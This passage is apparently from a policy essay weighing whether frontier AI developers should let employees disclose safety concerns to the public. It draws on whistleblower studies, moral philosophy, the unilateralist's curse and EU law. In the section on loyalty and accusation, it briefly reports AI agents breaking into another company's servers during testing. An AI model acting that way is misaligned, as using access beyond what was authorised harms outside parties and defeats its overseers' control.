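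*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on how whistleblowers behave. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range, counting every unclear case as "no" for the lower figure and as "yes" for the higher one.

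| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Whistleblower lost a job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed the person's career | 43–57% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |
| Moral motives played a part | At least 87% |
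| A grudge played a part | At least 33% |

The third claim would predict this movement from inside to outside, since fewer of these people would have gone elsewhere if internal processes had satisfied them. In Transformer, a journalist who had covered Edward Snowden's leaks for the Guardian writes that almost all of his sources had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the media or legislators. Still, half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers went outside with their first report, so we can't assume that everyone who leaks has tried internal channels first.

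This evidence is limited because the sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. It leaves out employees whose managers fixed the problem and those whom the newspapers ignored. The sample therefore probably exaggerates how often people end up going outside their organization, and it cannot show how often doing so works. It may also exaggerate retaliation, because a punished employee makes a better story. Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias and think it explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity. However, other research also suggests that retaliation is common. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that in about four-fifths of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

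None of these studies measures what happens when employees go public. Beri and Baker grouped regulators and newspapers as "external" parties. Stubben and Welch studied reports that stayed inside the company. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied how frauds came to light, so their data would exclude disclosures that turned out to be wrong and dangers that were legal. Nobody has compared companies that permit public disclosure with companies that forbid it, and the comparison isn't yet possible in AI because no frontier developer has adopted the fourth principle. The fourth claim therefore rests on individual cases and on reasoning about incentives.

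### Deterrence without disclosure

Permission to disclose could be valuable even if nobody ever used it, because of its effect on a company's incentives. Suppose engineers find a flaw in a model that would cost the company $20 million to fix. If the company doesn't fix it and the public finds out, the company will lose $200 million in customers, lawsuits and delays. Let *p* be the probability that the public finds out. A company that considers only its own finances compares a certain cost of $20 million with an expected loss of *p* × $200 million, so it fixes the flaw when *p* is greater than 20/200, or 10%.

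If fear of dismissal keeps *p* at 4%, the expected loss is $8 million and the company does not fix the flaw. A promise not to retaliate that raises *p* to 12% increases the expected loss to $24 million, so the company pays for the repair and the engineers have nothing to reveal. Someone who later counted the disclosures made under the promise would find none and might wrongly conclude that it had achieved nothing.

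A small increase in each employee's willingness to go public can be enough to make a company act. Suppose ten employees know about a flaw and each has an independent 1% chance of disclosing it publicly. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, which is just too low to make the company act. If each employee's chance rises to 2%, the chance of at least one disclosure rises to about 18%.

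The example leaves out a third option, hiding the flaw better. If the company spends $5 million restricting who knows about the flaw, and this brings *p* back down from 12% to 4%, its total expected cost is $5 million plus $8 million, or $13 million, which is cheaper than fixing it. A promise not to punish disclosure doesn't stop a company from telling fewer people, so the deterrent is most reliable for problems that many employees must know about to do their jobs.

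False alarms weaken the deterrent too. Beri and Baker argue that if false reports succeed often enough, a firm will expect to pay fines whether or not it obeys the rules, and will have less reason to obey them. The same applies to bad publicity. Let *f* be the probability that the company suffers the same $200 million loss from a mistaken story even though it has fixed the flaw. Fixing the flaw then saves only (*p* − *f*) × $200 million. With *p* at 12% and *f* at 5%, that is $14 million, and the company will not spend $20 million to save it. The deterrent effect of permitting disclosure therefore depends on how much more likely a careless company is than a careful one to face a damaging story, and there is none if both are equally likely to face one.

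The example also depends on the public reacting in proportion to the danger. A trivial flaw that makes a good headline could cost a developer $200 million, while a serious one that takes three pages to explain might cost almost nothing. Managers would then spend money fixing the flaws that looked worst to the public.

A board that wants to hear bad news can benefit from promising not to punish people who go public after the company ignores them, even though the promise raises the company's expected losses. The person who decides whether to fix a flaw is often a manager with a launch date to meet, who would bear little of the $200 million. The directors and shareholders would bear much more, and they may not know that the flaw exists. The promise gives a manager who receives a complaint a reason to pass it upwards instead of burying it. No study has measured this benefit.

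### Adding up the benefits and costs

The fifth claim depends on a comparison that nobody can make precisely. Some disclosures under the permission would reveal a real danger that the company had failed to deal with. Others would be mistaken, or would reveal secrets without any benefit. If a justified disclosure does, on average, ten times as much good as an unjustified one does harm, the permission is worth having when more than one disclosure in eleven is justified, even before counting any deterrent effect. If the good and the harm are equal, more than half must be justified.

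People who fear an AI catastrophe will think the ratio is much higher than ten, because a single disclosure might prevent an enormous harm. Their opponents can reply that if AI is that dangerous, publishing a model's weights or a recipe for a weapon could also do enormous harm, which no correction can undo. Both sides can be right, because the first is thinking of facts such as a skipped test and the second is thinking of hazardous information.

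Expert opinion gives some support to whistleblower protection in general but does not settle this comparison. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. For each of four kinds of risk, between 66% and 75% agreed that whistleblower protections would effectively reduce it, and between 70% and 91% said the same of reporting safety incidents. The researchers asked about policies that let people report concerns without retaliation or restrictive agreements, and did not ask separately about going to the press. They also told the experts to assume that the measures would be legally required and well enforced, which is not true of a company's voluntary promise. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry.

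A company could accept all five claims and still ask why it should permit disclosure, since it would bear most of the burden of a policy that would mostly benefit the public. Philosophers who write about whistleblowing have mostly discussed what the employee may or must do, but their answers are also relevant to this question.

### Preventing harm

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations, which Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces. Workers are morally permitted to go public about the safety of a product if three conditions hold:

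1. The product will do "serious and considerable" harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. Their superiors have not satisfied them, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors.

Going public becomes an obligation only if two more conditions hold. The worker must have documented evidence that would "convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that the company is wrong, and there must be strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

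De George's rule has no legal condition, so it can cover Bullock and Arnold's imaginary company whether or not the release was legal. The rule is harder to apply when the harm is uncertain. De George writes of harm that the product *will* do, and nobody can be sure that criminals will use the model to attack a hospital. But requiring certainty would also exclude most ordinary engineering hazards. A badly designed fuel tank kills people only in certain kinds of crash, so an engineer who knows about the flaw can't say that any particular car will burn. It makes more sense to read the condition as covering a serious risk of serious harm. On that reading, an employee who had taken the test results to the board without success could permissibly go public.

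She would seldom be obliged to disclose. The test results might convince an impartial observer that the model can plan an attack, but it is harder to prove that the company was wrong to release it, because there is little agreement on how to measure AI risk. She would also rarely have strong evidence that a newspaper article would stop the release. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, De George's view reflects the general rule that people need not make huge personal sacrifices for others, even when a great deal is at stake. This fits the fourth principle well, since the signatories asked companies to permit disclosure and did not ask anyone to require it.

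De George expects an employee to take a concern as far as the board before going public. The open letter also expects her to try regulators and an independent organisation, if an adequate process reaches them. If no such process exists, the letter is more lenient than De George and lets her go straight to the public. Kenyon gives a reason for this leniency in *Repercussions and responsibility*. Telling superiors first is reasonably safe for someone with seniority and credibility, but it may only give the company a chance to silence a more vulnerable employee before anyone else hears her concern.

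### Avoiding complicity

Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, thought that accounts like De George's did not fit the facts. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he tested his alternative on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and later testified to the commission investigating its destruction. Boisjoly's testimony could not save the crew, so it cannot be justified as a way of preventing that harm. The same problem applies to whoever gave the press OpenAI's emails about monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, although one could say in both cases that the disclosure might prevent the next disaster.

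For Davis, the point of whistleblowing is to avoid taking part in a wrong. An employee must speak out if she believes that her company is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. According to Kenyon's summary, this duty applies only if she is a voluntary member of the organisation and her beliefs are justified and true.

This account also works for conduct that breaks no law, and it deals better with uncertainty about future harm. The company in Bullock and Arnold's example lied about its test results. The lie is wrong even if no one ever uses the model for an attack, so the employee doesn't have to predict one. If the company had told the truth and released the model anyway, she would have to show that exposing the public to such a risk was itself wrong. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and because Davis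 requires her belief to be true, she might never find out whether she had met his conditions.

Davis's argument also doesn't fully support the fourth principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his account covers only current insiders, so Snowden and the tobacco industry's Jeffrey Wigand don't count as whistleblowers. Eight of the thirteen people who signed the open letter had already left their companies. A former employee who wants to warn the public is usually trying to prevent harm, and De George's account justifies her disclosure better than Davis's does.

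Where the complicity argument applies, it counts against employers who punish disclosure. A researcher who helped build the model, and whose company has ignored her warnings, must either go public or keep contributing to what she believes is wrong. If she resigns but stays silent, the model will still be released with her work in it. A company that threatens to sue her for speaking out is pressing her to remain complicit, which is more than loyalty requires.

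### Loyalty and accusation

The philosopher Sissela Bok took the objections to whistleblowing more seriously than most of its defenders do. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980), she described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. In doing so, she argued, they dissent from a decision, breach a loyalty to colleagues, and accuse particular people of being responsible.

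Philosophers disagree about whether employees owe their company loyalty. Ronald Duska argues that they exchange labour for money and owe the company no loyalty, while many business ethicists think they have a duty of loyalty that stronger duties can outweigh. The fourth principle doesn't depend on Duska being right. Staff who follow it try other processes first and reveal no more than they need to, as a loyal person would if they thought the public's safety mattered more. Loyalty to colleagues is harder to dismiss than loyalty to a corporation, because teammates may lose a project or their reputations over something they didn't decide.

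Because a warning is also an accusation, it has to meet a higher standard. Bok thought that an alarm should concern a specific danger that is present or imminent, because a vague prediction about the distant future gives nobody a fair chance to answer it. Many warnings about AI fail this standard, including Coxon's claim that two companies were gambling with everyone's lives, although he did not need the fourth principle to make it. A report that a company skipped a particular test on a model it plans to release on Friday is specific and imminent, even if the harm that might follow is uncertain. Bok would also have excluded problems in a system that is still far from use. That would rule out fewer warnings about AI than one might expect, because models can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during testing.

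None of this proves that an employer must tolerate a justified disclosure. A person can be right to break a promise and still owe something to whoever relied on it. But the employer's own conduct also matters. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) distinguish whistleblowing as a last resort, an extraordinary act of individual conscience, from whistleblowing as an ordinary duty that helps an organisation correct its mistakes. If a company asks its staff to report dangers as part of their jobs, an employee who does so and gets no answer has done what the company asked. It would be unfair to punish her for then turning to the last resort, because the company's failure left her no other option. Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects that treating whistleblowing as an ordinary duty suits only organisations that are already transparent and work well. For a company that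 keeps many legitimate secrets, some of them dangerous, the fairness of a promise to tolerate disclosure also depends on what else an employee might reveal under it.

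## The case against permitting public disclosure

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, was one of the sharpest critics of the fourth principle. In his reply to the signatories, which appears in *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form but called this one "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they liked on their own judgement. The letter asks for less than that, since it permits disclosure only after other processes have failed and bars staff from revealing more than they need to. But employees would initially decide for themselves whether those conditions hold, and most objections to the principle are based on this.

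### Trust inside the company

Achiam mainly worried that managers would stop talking to safety staff. Researchers at AI companies had long discussed in public whether AI might kill everyone, often with their leaders' support. He argued that this freedom depended on a single rule, that nobody shares confidential information. He told the signatories "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings" if they announced that they might talk about the launch afterwards. Excluding the people whose job is to spot dangers would let flaws they might have caught reach the public.

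Meta's experience suggests that leaks make managers less open. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg complained to staff that "everything I say leaks", according to *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel* (Pringle, 2025). He said he wanted to speak openly but that the leaks destroyed value. The Independent reported that Meta had changed its company-wide meetings to prevent leaks, turning off comments and skipping questions whose answers might be "unproductive" if they got out. Employees who had never leaked anything lost a chance to question their chief executive. But Meta forbids leaks and had recently dismissed people for them, and somebody still leaked the memo that threatened further dismissals. The episode doesn't show that a narrow permission to disclose would produce many more leaks.

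OpenAI also restricted what its own staff could know, mainly because it feared rivals and spies, even though it had not adopted the fourth principle. During development of its o1 model, only people cleared for the project could discuss it, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, though OpenAI later refined the approach.

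This evidence supports both sides. Companies already compartmentalise information, so permitting public disclosure would not end a period of open sharing among staff. But a company with clearance lists can easily exclude its safety team by leaving a few names off.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with Achiam, citing her own experience. Colleagues had invited her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop the launch, because they did not want to release something with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. This is one person's experience at one company, and it answers only part of Achiam's point, because stopping a launch internally is different from telling a newspaper about the discussions. But it does show that managers will accept a good deal of risk from somebody whose judgement they respect.

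Invented numbers can illustrate how much lost trust would matter. Suppose a safety team hears about 50 serious problems a year and gets 40 of them fixed. If permitting public disclosure makes managers warier and the team hears about only 45, it will get 36 fixed at the same rate. The permission would then have to bring about at least four other repairs a year, through publicity or the fear of it, to make up the difference. That is possible, but the handful of known disclosures at AI companies since 2024 could not plausibly account for that many. Most of the benefit would have to come from deterrence, and nobody has measured that effect or the effect of lost trust.

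Employees also lose trust in their employers. OpenAI justified its October 2026 dismissals by saying it needed a high degree of trust. ABC News reported that the three researchers feared the company's handling of the affair had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who expects punishment for speaking will also put less in writing and raise fewer doubts, so her managers will know less.

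Part of Achiam's objection still holds. A company can promise not to dismiss or sue an employee who has gone public, but it can hardly promise that her colleagues will confide in her again. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signatories, doubted for a similar reason that any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and concluded that the fourth principle as written would do more harm than good. But he thought it highly reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue or blackball people for sounding the alarm. An employer that followed this approach could move the employee off secret projects without threatening her equity, savings or next job.

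### Information that nobody can take back

In the late 1970s, the staff of the magazine The Progressive worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism. They believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War by keeping policy in the hands of a security elite, and that this outweighed any help they gave to countries without the bomb. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the case without deciding whether the magazine was wrong. If it was, it could not have undone the mistake. A company can stop the damage from a false report that it skipped a test by producing the test records, but a correct recipe for a pathogen goes on doing damage even after everyone agrees that it should not have been published.

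Achiam said that disclosing confidential information from a frontier developer, however good the intentions, "can be outright dangerous". The usual reply, a good one for most warnings, is that a careful employee can describe a danger without explaining how to cause it. Bommasani and colleagues think that developers can publish general details of a model's risks without harming security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. For specific vulnerabilities, they would notify whoever can fix them before anyone tells the public. They also note that secrecy alone is a poor defence in computer security, where coordinated disclosure of flaws makes systems safer.

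The reply works less well for warnings about what a model can do, because a dangerous ability is usually also a valuable one. An employee who reveals that her company's unreleased model can design a working enzyme or break into a bank's computers tells every rival and every foreign military that this is possible, even if she shares no code. They will then spend money pursuing it that they might have spent on something less promising.

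Some information matters for both safety and competition. OpenAI's reasoning models were trained through trial and error to work through problems in writing before answering, and this method turned out to be very important for both, according to Buck in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the Redwood Research blog. He says OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. Earlier disclosure would have helped outside safety researchers, because o1 changed what they needed to study, but it would also have helped every competitor. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew, so a developer can misjudge the value of its own secrets.

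Buck nonetheless doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce". Developers that publish their models' weights are not far behind, even with less computing power and worse data. He thinks technical advances in architecture and algorithms have been the least important kind of inside information for safety. He considers it more important to know how companies train models to behave and how their leaders react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. Outsiders find the leaders' reactions hard to judge, but these are not really secret, and a rival couldn't use them. If he is right, there is fairly little overlap between the information the public most needs and the information competitors would most like to steal.

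Some information about risk is also hazardous to publish, and a company's failure to respond to a concern doesn't change what a terrorist or a rival could do with it. The hazard objection therefore defeats any permission that doesn't exclude hazardous information, however badly internal processes have failed, but it is a very weak objection to telling the public that a test never took place.

### Honest employees who are wrong

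An employee of a compartmentalised company sees only part of what the company is doing. Buck guesses that a technical employee has more than half of the knowledge that a chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks, but the missing part leaves room for serious mistakes. An engineer may know that her team never ran its evaluation, but not that another team ran a better one on a project she has no clearance for.

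Bostrom and colleagues explain why a company can't ignore such mistakes, even if they are rare, when many people can each act alone. They call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that disclosing some fact would do more harm than good. Everyone who knows the fact wants to do the right thing, and nearly all of them correctly judge that it should stay secret. But the secret comes out if even one of them judges otherwise, so the outcome depends on whoever is most mistaken in favour of disclosure, not on the average opinion. Auctions have the same structure. If every bidder honestly estimates an oil field's value, the winner has probably guessed too high.

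If each of *N* employees has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging disclosure to be warranted, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 1%, this is about 18% with 20 informed employees and about 99% with 500. The same arithmetic makes even a small willingness to speak an effective deterrent against careless companies, so a company can't have the deterrent without some of the false alarms.

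A second opinion can prevent most wrong disclosures. If an employee may go public only when a reviewer agrees, and the reviewer mistakenly approves 10% of the disclosures that would be wrong, the review blocks the other 90%.

| Informed employees | Chance of a wrongful disclosure, no reviewer | One reviewer rules once on the whole matter | A fresh, independent ruling on every request |
|---|---|---|---|
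| 20 | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% | 39% |

The last column shows a risk in designing such a system. If 500 people can each ask to disclose the same information, and each request goes to a reviewer who doesn't know about the earlier rulings, a reviewer may eventually approve a mistaken request. The reviewer has to rule once on the information, whoever asks, and keep to that ruling unless new facts appear.

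These figures hold only if employees make their mistakes independently, but colleagues read the same documents and talk to each other. If all 500 relied on one misleading memo and reasoned about it identically, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would be 1%. The chance at any actual company is somewhere between 1% and 99%, a range too wide to be very informative. The reviewer's errors must also be independent of the employee's. A reviewer who works from the same misleading memo could approve a bad request far more often than 10% of the time.

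The model also assumes that anyone who thinks disclosure is warranted will disclose. At AI companies most of them probably don't, because they expect to lose their jobs. Bostrom and colleagues concede that where people already have strong reasons not to act alone, telling them to conform more would make matters worse. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with his clearance presumably thought the papers should stay secret, so a vote among them would have stopped him. They answer in part that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted to know. They also suspect that people are more likely to remember lone actors who turned out to be right than those who did damage.

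*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the argument, observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. That is a fair warning about executives who might cite it, but the chance that someone discloses mistakenly still rises with the number of employees who can disclose.

A sensible employee can correct for the unilateralist's curse herself. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* starts from the fact that the basic model describes naive people, who learn nothing from what others in the same position do. Someone less naive would ask why, if the danger is so clear, nineteen colleagues with the same evidence have kept quiet. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model with four people, each should act only when her estimate of the benefit is above zero by at least one standard deviation of her own error. But silence among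 AI staff is hard to interpret, because the nineteen may have concluded that the AI system is safe or may be afraid of losing their jobs. A company that punishes dissent prevents employees from learning what their colleagues really think, which is the best check on their own judgement.

There is also the opposite danger, that nobody speaks when disclosure is warranted because each employee expects someone else to do it. Suppose each of 20 informed employees would have a 10% chance of speaking if she thought it was up to her alone. The chance that at least one speaks is then about 88%. If each instead assumes that someone more senior or with less to lose will speak, and her own chance falls to 1%, the chance that anyone speaks drops to about 18%. Adding more witnesses may not help, since each new one gives the others a further reason to wait.

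Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can with a veto. One competent reviewer is a safeguard, but each additional reviewer with a veto makes it more likely that a justified disclosure will be blocked. If five reviewers had to agree, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, about 41% of justified disclosures would fail.

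The other kind of error, mistaking a lost argument for a failed process, may be easier to reduce. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a dissent channel for technical staff on a hypothetical government project to build very advanced AI. The channel would have to *resolve* concerns, and a surrogate would argue the dissenter's case so that she could stay anonymous. A similar channel at a company would give the employee either a decision with reasons or a clear record that nobody had reached one. She might still think the decision foolish, but she could no longer sincerely confuse being overruled with being ignored. That confusion probably accounts for a good share of the mistakes executives worry about.

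The unilateralist's curse is a strong argument against letting each employee decide alone, but a much weaker argument for letting the company decide, because its executives all answer to the same investors and are therefore likely to make the same mistakes.

### Grudges and money

Some employees will also act in bad faith, and those about to lose their jobs have the most to gain from a promise of protection. An engineer who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a vague safety concern, wait for an unsatisfying reply, and give a journalist something confidential. When the company then fires her, the dismissal looks like retaliation. Transformer notes that companies sometimes dispute whether the source of a damaging story was a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee, and in some cases the companies will be right.

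The financial temptation to leak is larger in AI than in most industries, because staff move constantly between a few rivals and hold shares whose value depends on which company is ahead. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) counts more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI, and reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from potential hires. The allegation is unproven and does not concern safety, but it describes a market in which an employee's knowledge of her current employer can help her get her next job. A researcher with an offer from a competitor might therefore have both ethical and career reasons to leak the same information.

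Defenders of whistleblowers usually answer that motives don't matter if the information is true. They are right about the information, since a report that a company skipped a test is no less true when it comes from a bitter person. The fourth principle also covers only people who share information publicly, so it would not protect an employee who privately passed a training method to her future boss. One company's promise would not excuse someone who bet against its shares before the story appeared either, because the promise does not bind prosecutors.

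Motives affect what people choose to reveal. An employee with a grudge will tend to pick the most embarrassing document over the most important one, and leave out emails showing that her manager took the problem seriously. A journalist can check whether a document is genuine much more easily than whether it is representative. This is a reason to judge a disclosure by its contents and by whether the employee had reasonable grounds for it, and to be suspicious of anything in it unrelated to risk.

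Mowshowitz proposed that companies adopt the first three principles properly but keep the punishment for public disclosure. They would then rely on what he calls an honour system, in which a person who believes the danger is great enough breaks the rule and takes the consequences. He describes this as a duty to warn rather than a right to warn. In his view, the punishment would be severe enough that nobody would leak for trivial reasons.

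Punishing employees for public disclosure is an attractive idea, but it would affect them unevenly. An engineer who is already leaving with an offer from a rival has very little to lose, while a colleague with two children, a work visa and mostly unvested equity could lose nearly everything. Punishment therefore discourages the colleague far more, even though she is the one with no obvious reason to lie. It also discourages people who have doubts more than people who are certain, and those who are certain about AI risk are not noticeably more reliable. Companies would do better to protect disclosure and keep managing performance in the ordinary way, with dated written records. A company that has documented six months of poor work before an employee's first safety complaint has a decent answer to a claim of retaliation. It would lose the convenience of dismissing people without explanation,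 which is a real disadvantage in a country with at-will employment.

### Whether a confidential report would be enough

If a worried employee could safely take everything she knows to a competent regulator, or to an independent evaluator with access to the company's systems, her managers would have less reason to fear press coverage. Hazardous details would stay with a few people who know how to handle them. Someone with a wider view could tell her about the other team's evaluation, and the process would be of little use to anyone who only wanted to embarrass the company. This is the best argument against the fourth principle, because it accepts nearly everything the signatories said about the need for warnings and proposes a less harmful way to get them.

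Researchers studying sensitive AI information in other settings have also preferred discretion. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways for states to check each other's compliance with agreed rules, including a whistleblower programme that would be "narrowly scoped" and "non-public". They like the programme because it is simple, has precedents and needs no new technology, but they call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can share sensitive commercial information with a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it.

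All of this assumes that whoever receives a report can act on it. The programme that Baker and colleagues describe would enforce an agreement, so reports of violations would go to people who already have a rule to apply. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume competent regulators. An employee deciding whether to go public can't assume that, and the three ways an official might fall short have different remedies.

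An official who receives an employee's report may have no authority to stop a model's release, because no law forbids it. If he agrees that the model is dangerous, he can help only by warning others. If he may publish a warning in his own name, the public learns what it needs to know without the employee having to go public. If the law requires him to keep the report confidential, the same confidentiality that made reporting to him attractive prevents him from warning anyone.

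A lack of expertise is easier to repair, because a regulator can hire experts or consult an evaluator. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have the technical knowledge that most agencies lack, but they cannot order anyone to act, and the companies can redact some of the evaluators' findings. An evaluator who assesses the danger and a regulator who acts on the assessment might together be an adequate recipient of employees' disclosures.

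The hardest case is an official who lacks the *will* to act. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be backing away from stricter rules on large-scale AI, each afraid of falling behind the other. An official who shares that fear could fully understand the report, have the power to intervene, and decide that the risk is worth running. The employee may simply have lost the argument again, this time to someone with a better claim to decide than her employer had. Whether she has lost the argument or the process has failed seems to depend on whether the decision is public. If the government announces that it has considered the danger and will allow the project, voters can object, and she has no special right to overrule them by publishing secrets. But if it decides in private, nobody outside can hold it to account unless she discloses what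 she knows.

Achiam suggested a different substitute, which was to let staff discuss risks without confidential material. He thought this would have been enough. Staff already do this, and not only in resignation posts. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were going public with grave concerns, some of them quitting in protest. But Jacob Hilton, one of the letter's signatories, explained that AI companies mostly reassure the public through voluntary commitments, such as OpenAI's framework for testing dangerous abilities, and that outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company is keeping them. A researcher who says that she is frightened gives the public her opinion, but she would have to reveal confidential information to say that the company allowed four days for a test that needed three weeks.

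The confidential route is also less safe today than the argument requires. The first reports of OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, which Sinkewicz relayed, concerned alleged sharing with an outside AI safety organisation, not with the press. A company that opposes public disclosure because it considers evaluators the proper recipients should promise not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern with one.

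Sceptics can argue that permission to go public becomes less useful as regulators and other outside recipients get better at handling reports. If, for example, internal processes miss ten serious dangers a year and outside recipients deal with nine of them, the permission can help with at most one. Managers may still be almost as wary of safety staff as before, so even a modest loss of trust could outweigh the benefit.

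But the costs would also shrink. Under the open letter, employees with an adequate process would have to use it first, so most concerns would end there and a manager would have less to fear from any particular colleague. The tenth case is also unlikely to be typical, since it would tend to be one where the company and the government both wanted the project to go ahead, or where the evaluator had seen the problem and could not say so.

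Permitting public disclosure may also be necessary to get good recipients for internal reports. Mowshowitz, citing the signatories Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, writes that the letter was meant to bring about a proper reporting procedure, and that companies were unlikely to create one unless failing to do so had consequences. A developer that doesn't want employees talking to newspapers can make this rare by creating such a procedure. Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted evaluators without adopting the fourth principle, which counts against the claim that nothing else would get companies to act, although both did so largely on their own terms.

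The last difficulty with the confidential route is speed. Buck expects the information gap between insiders and outsiders to widen if AI dramatically speeds up AI research, because a company that is clearly ahead would feel less pressure to release its models and gossip might stop reaching outsiders. The public might then hear about a decision only after it was irreversible. An agency that took three months to assess a confidential report would also be too late, however competent and willing its staff were.

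## How whistleblower law treats disclosure to the public

European law protects employees who go to the press when the authorities have failed to act on certain dangers. American law protects many government employees who do the same, but hardly anyone at a private company. None of the main AI whistleblower bills in Congress would change that.

### Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive

The Whistleblower Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), sets minimum rules that member states had to write into national law by December 2021. It protects an employee only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and concerned a breach of the EU laws it covers. Article 15 then sets the conditions for going public. The ordinary route has three steps:

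1. She reports the breach to the competent authority. She may report it to her company first, but doesn't have to.
2. She waits for the authority's deadline, which is three months, or six "in duly justified cases".
3. If nobody has taken appropriate action by then, she may go public.

An employee who has told only her company doesn't qualify by this route, even if the company never answers. Companies have seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three more months to give feedback. If she reports to her company on 1 January, waits out the whole period and goes to the authority on 8 April, she might have to wait until 8 July to publish, or 8 October if the authority has good reason to take longer. If she went straight to the authority on 1 January, she could publish on 1 April or 1 July. Even three months is long enough for a developer to release the model that worried her.

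Under the directive, an authority can take appropriate action without doing what the whistleblower wanted. It can follow up a report by assessing it and closing the case, so an official who investigates properly and finds no breach has probably done enough. The biologist who lost her argument with the board would have a claim if the official never looked at her test results, but probably not if he looked at them and agreed with the company.

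An employee can go public without first making the reports or waiting if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. This exception would help an engineer who finds a grave flaw two days before a model's release, if releasing the model would break a law. The argument that the damage would be irreversible is clearest when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it can't recall them.

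An employee can also go public without using these channels first if she can show that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or has little prospect of success. The directive gives the examples of evidence that someone may conceal or destroy and an authority that is colluding with the company or is involved in the wrongdoing. Fearing only that her manager will punish her for using the company hotline is not enough, because she can still go to the authority, which must keep her identity confidential.

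The directive is more generous about whom it protects. Besides current and former employees, it covers contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees and job applicants. It also protects anonymous leakers whose employers later identify them, as might happen to the Axios sources if they worked in Europe. It forbids reprisals such as dismissal, bad references, ostracism and industry blacklisting. A person who knowingly publishes false information faces penalties and may have to pay compensation.

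### Breaches of the AI Act

At first, the EU's Whistleblower Directive covered warnings about AI companies only when they also concerned a subject it listed, such as product safety, personal data or network security. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extended the directive to all infringements of that Act from 2 August 2026. Before that date, the European Commission had opened a channel for reports to its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

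An employee can report only breaches of duties that already apply, and the AI Act's duties start on different dates. The duties that matter most at a frontier developer began in August 2025, but for models released before then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A skipped evaluation, a concealed incident or poorly secured model weights could therefore be a breach that an employee may eventually take to a newspaper. The directive also covers conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without literally breaking it, so a company could not easily get around the evaluation duty by running a worthless test.

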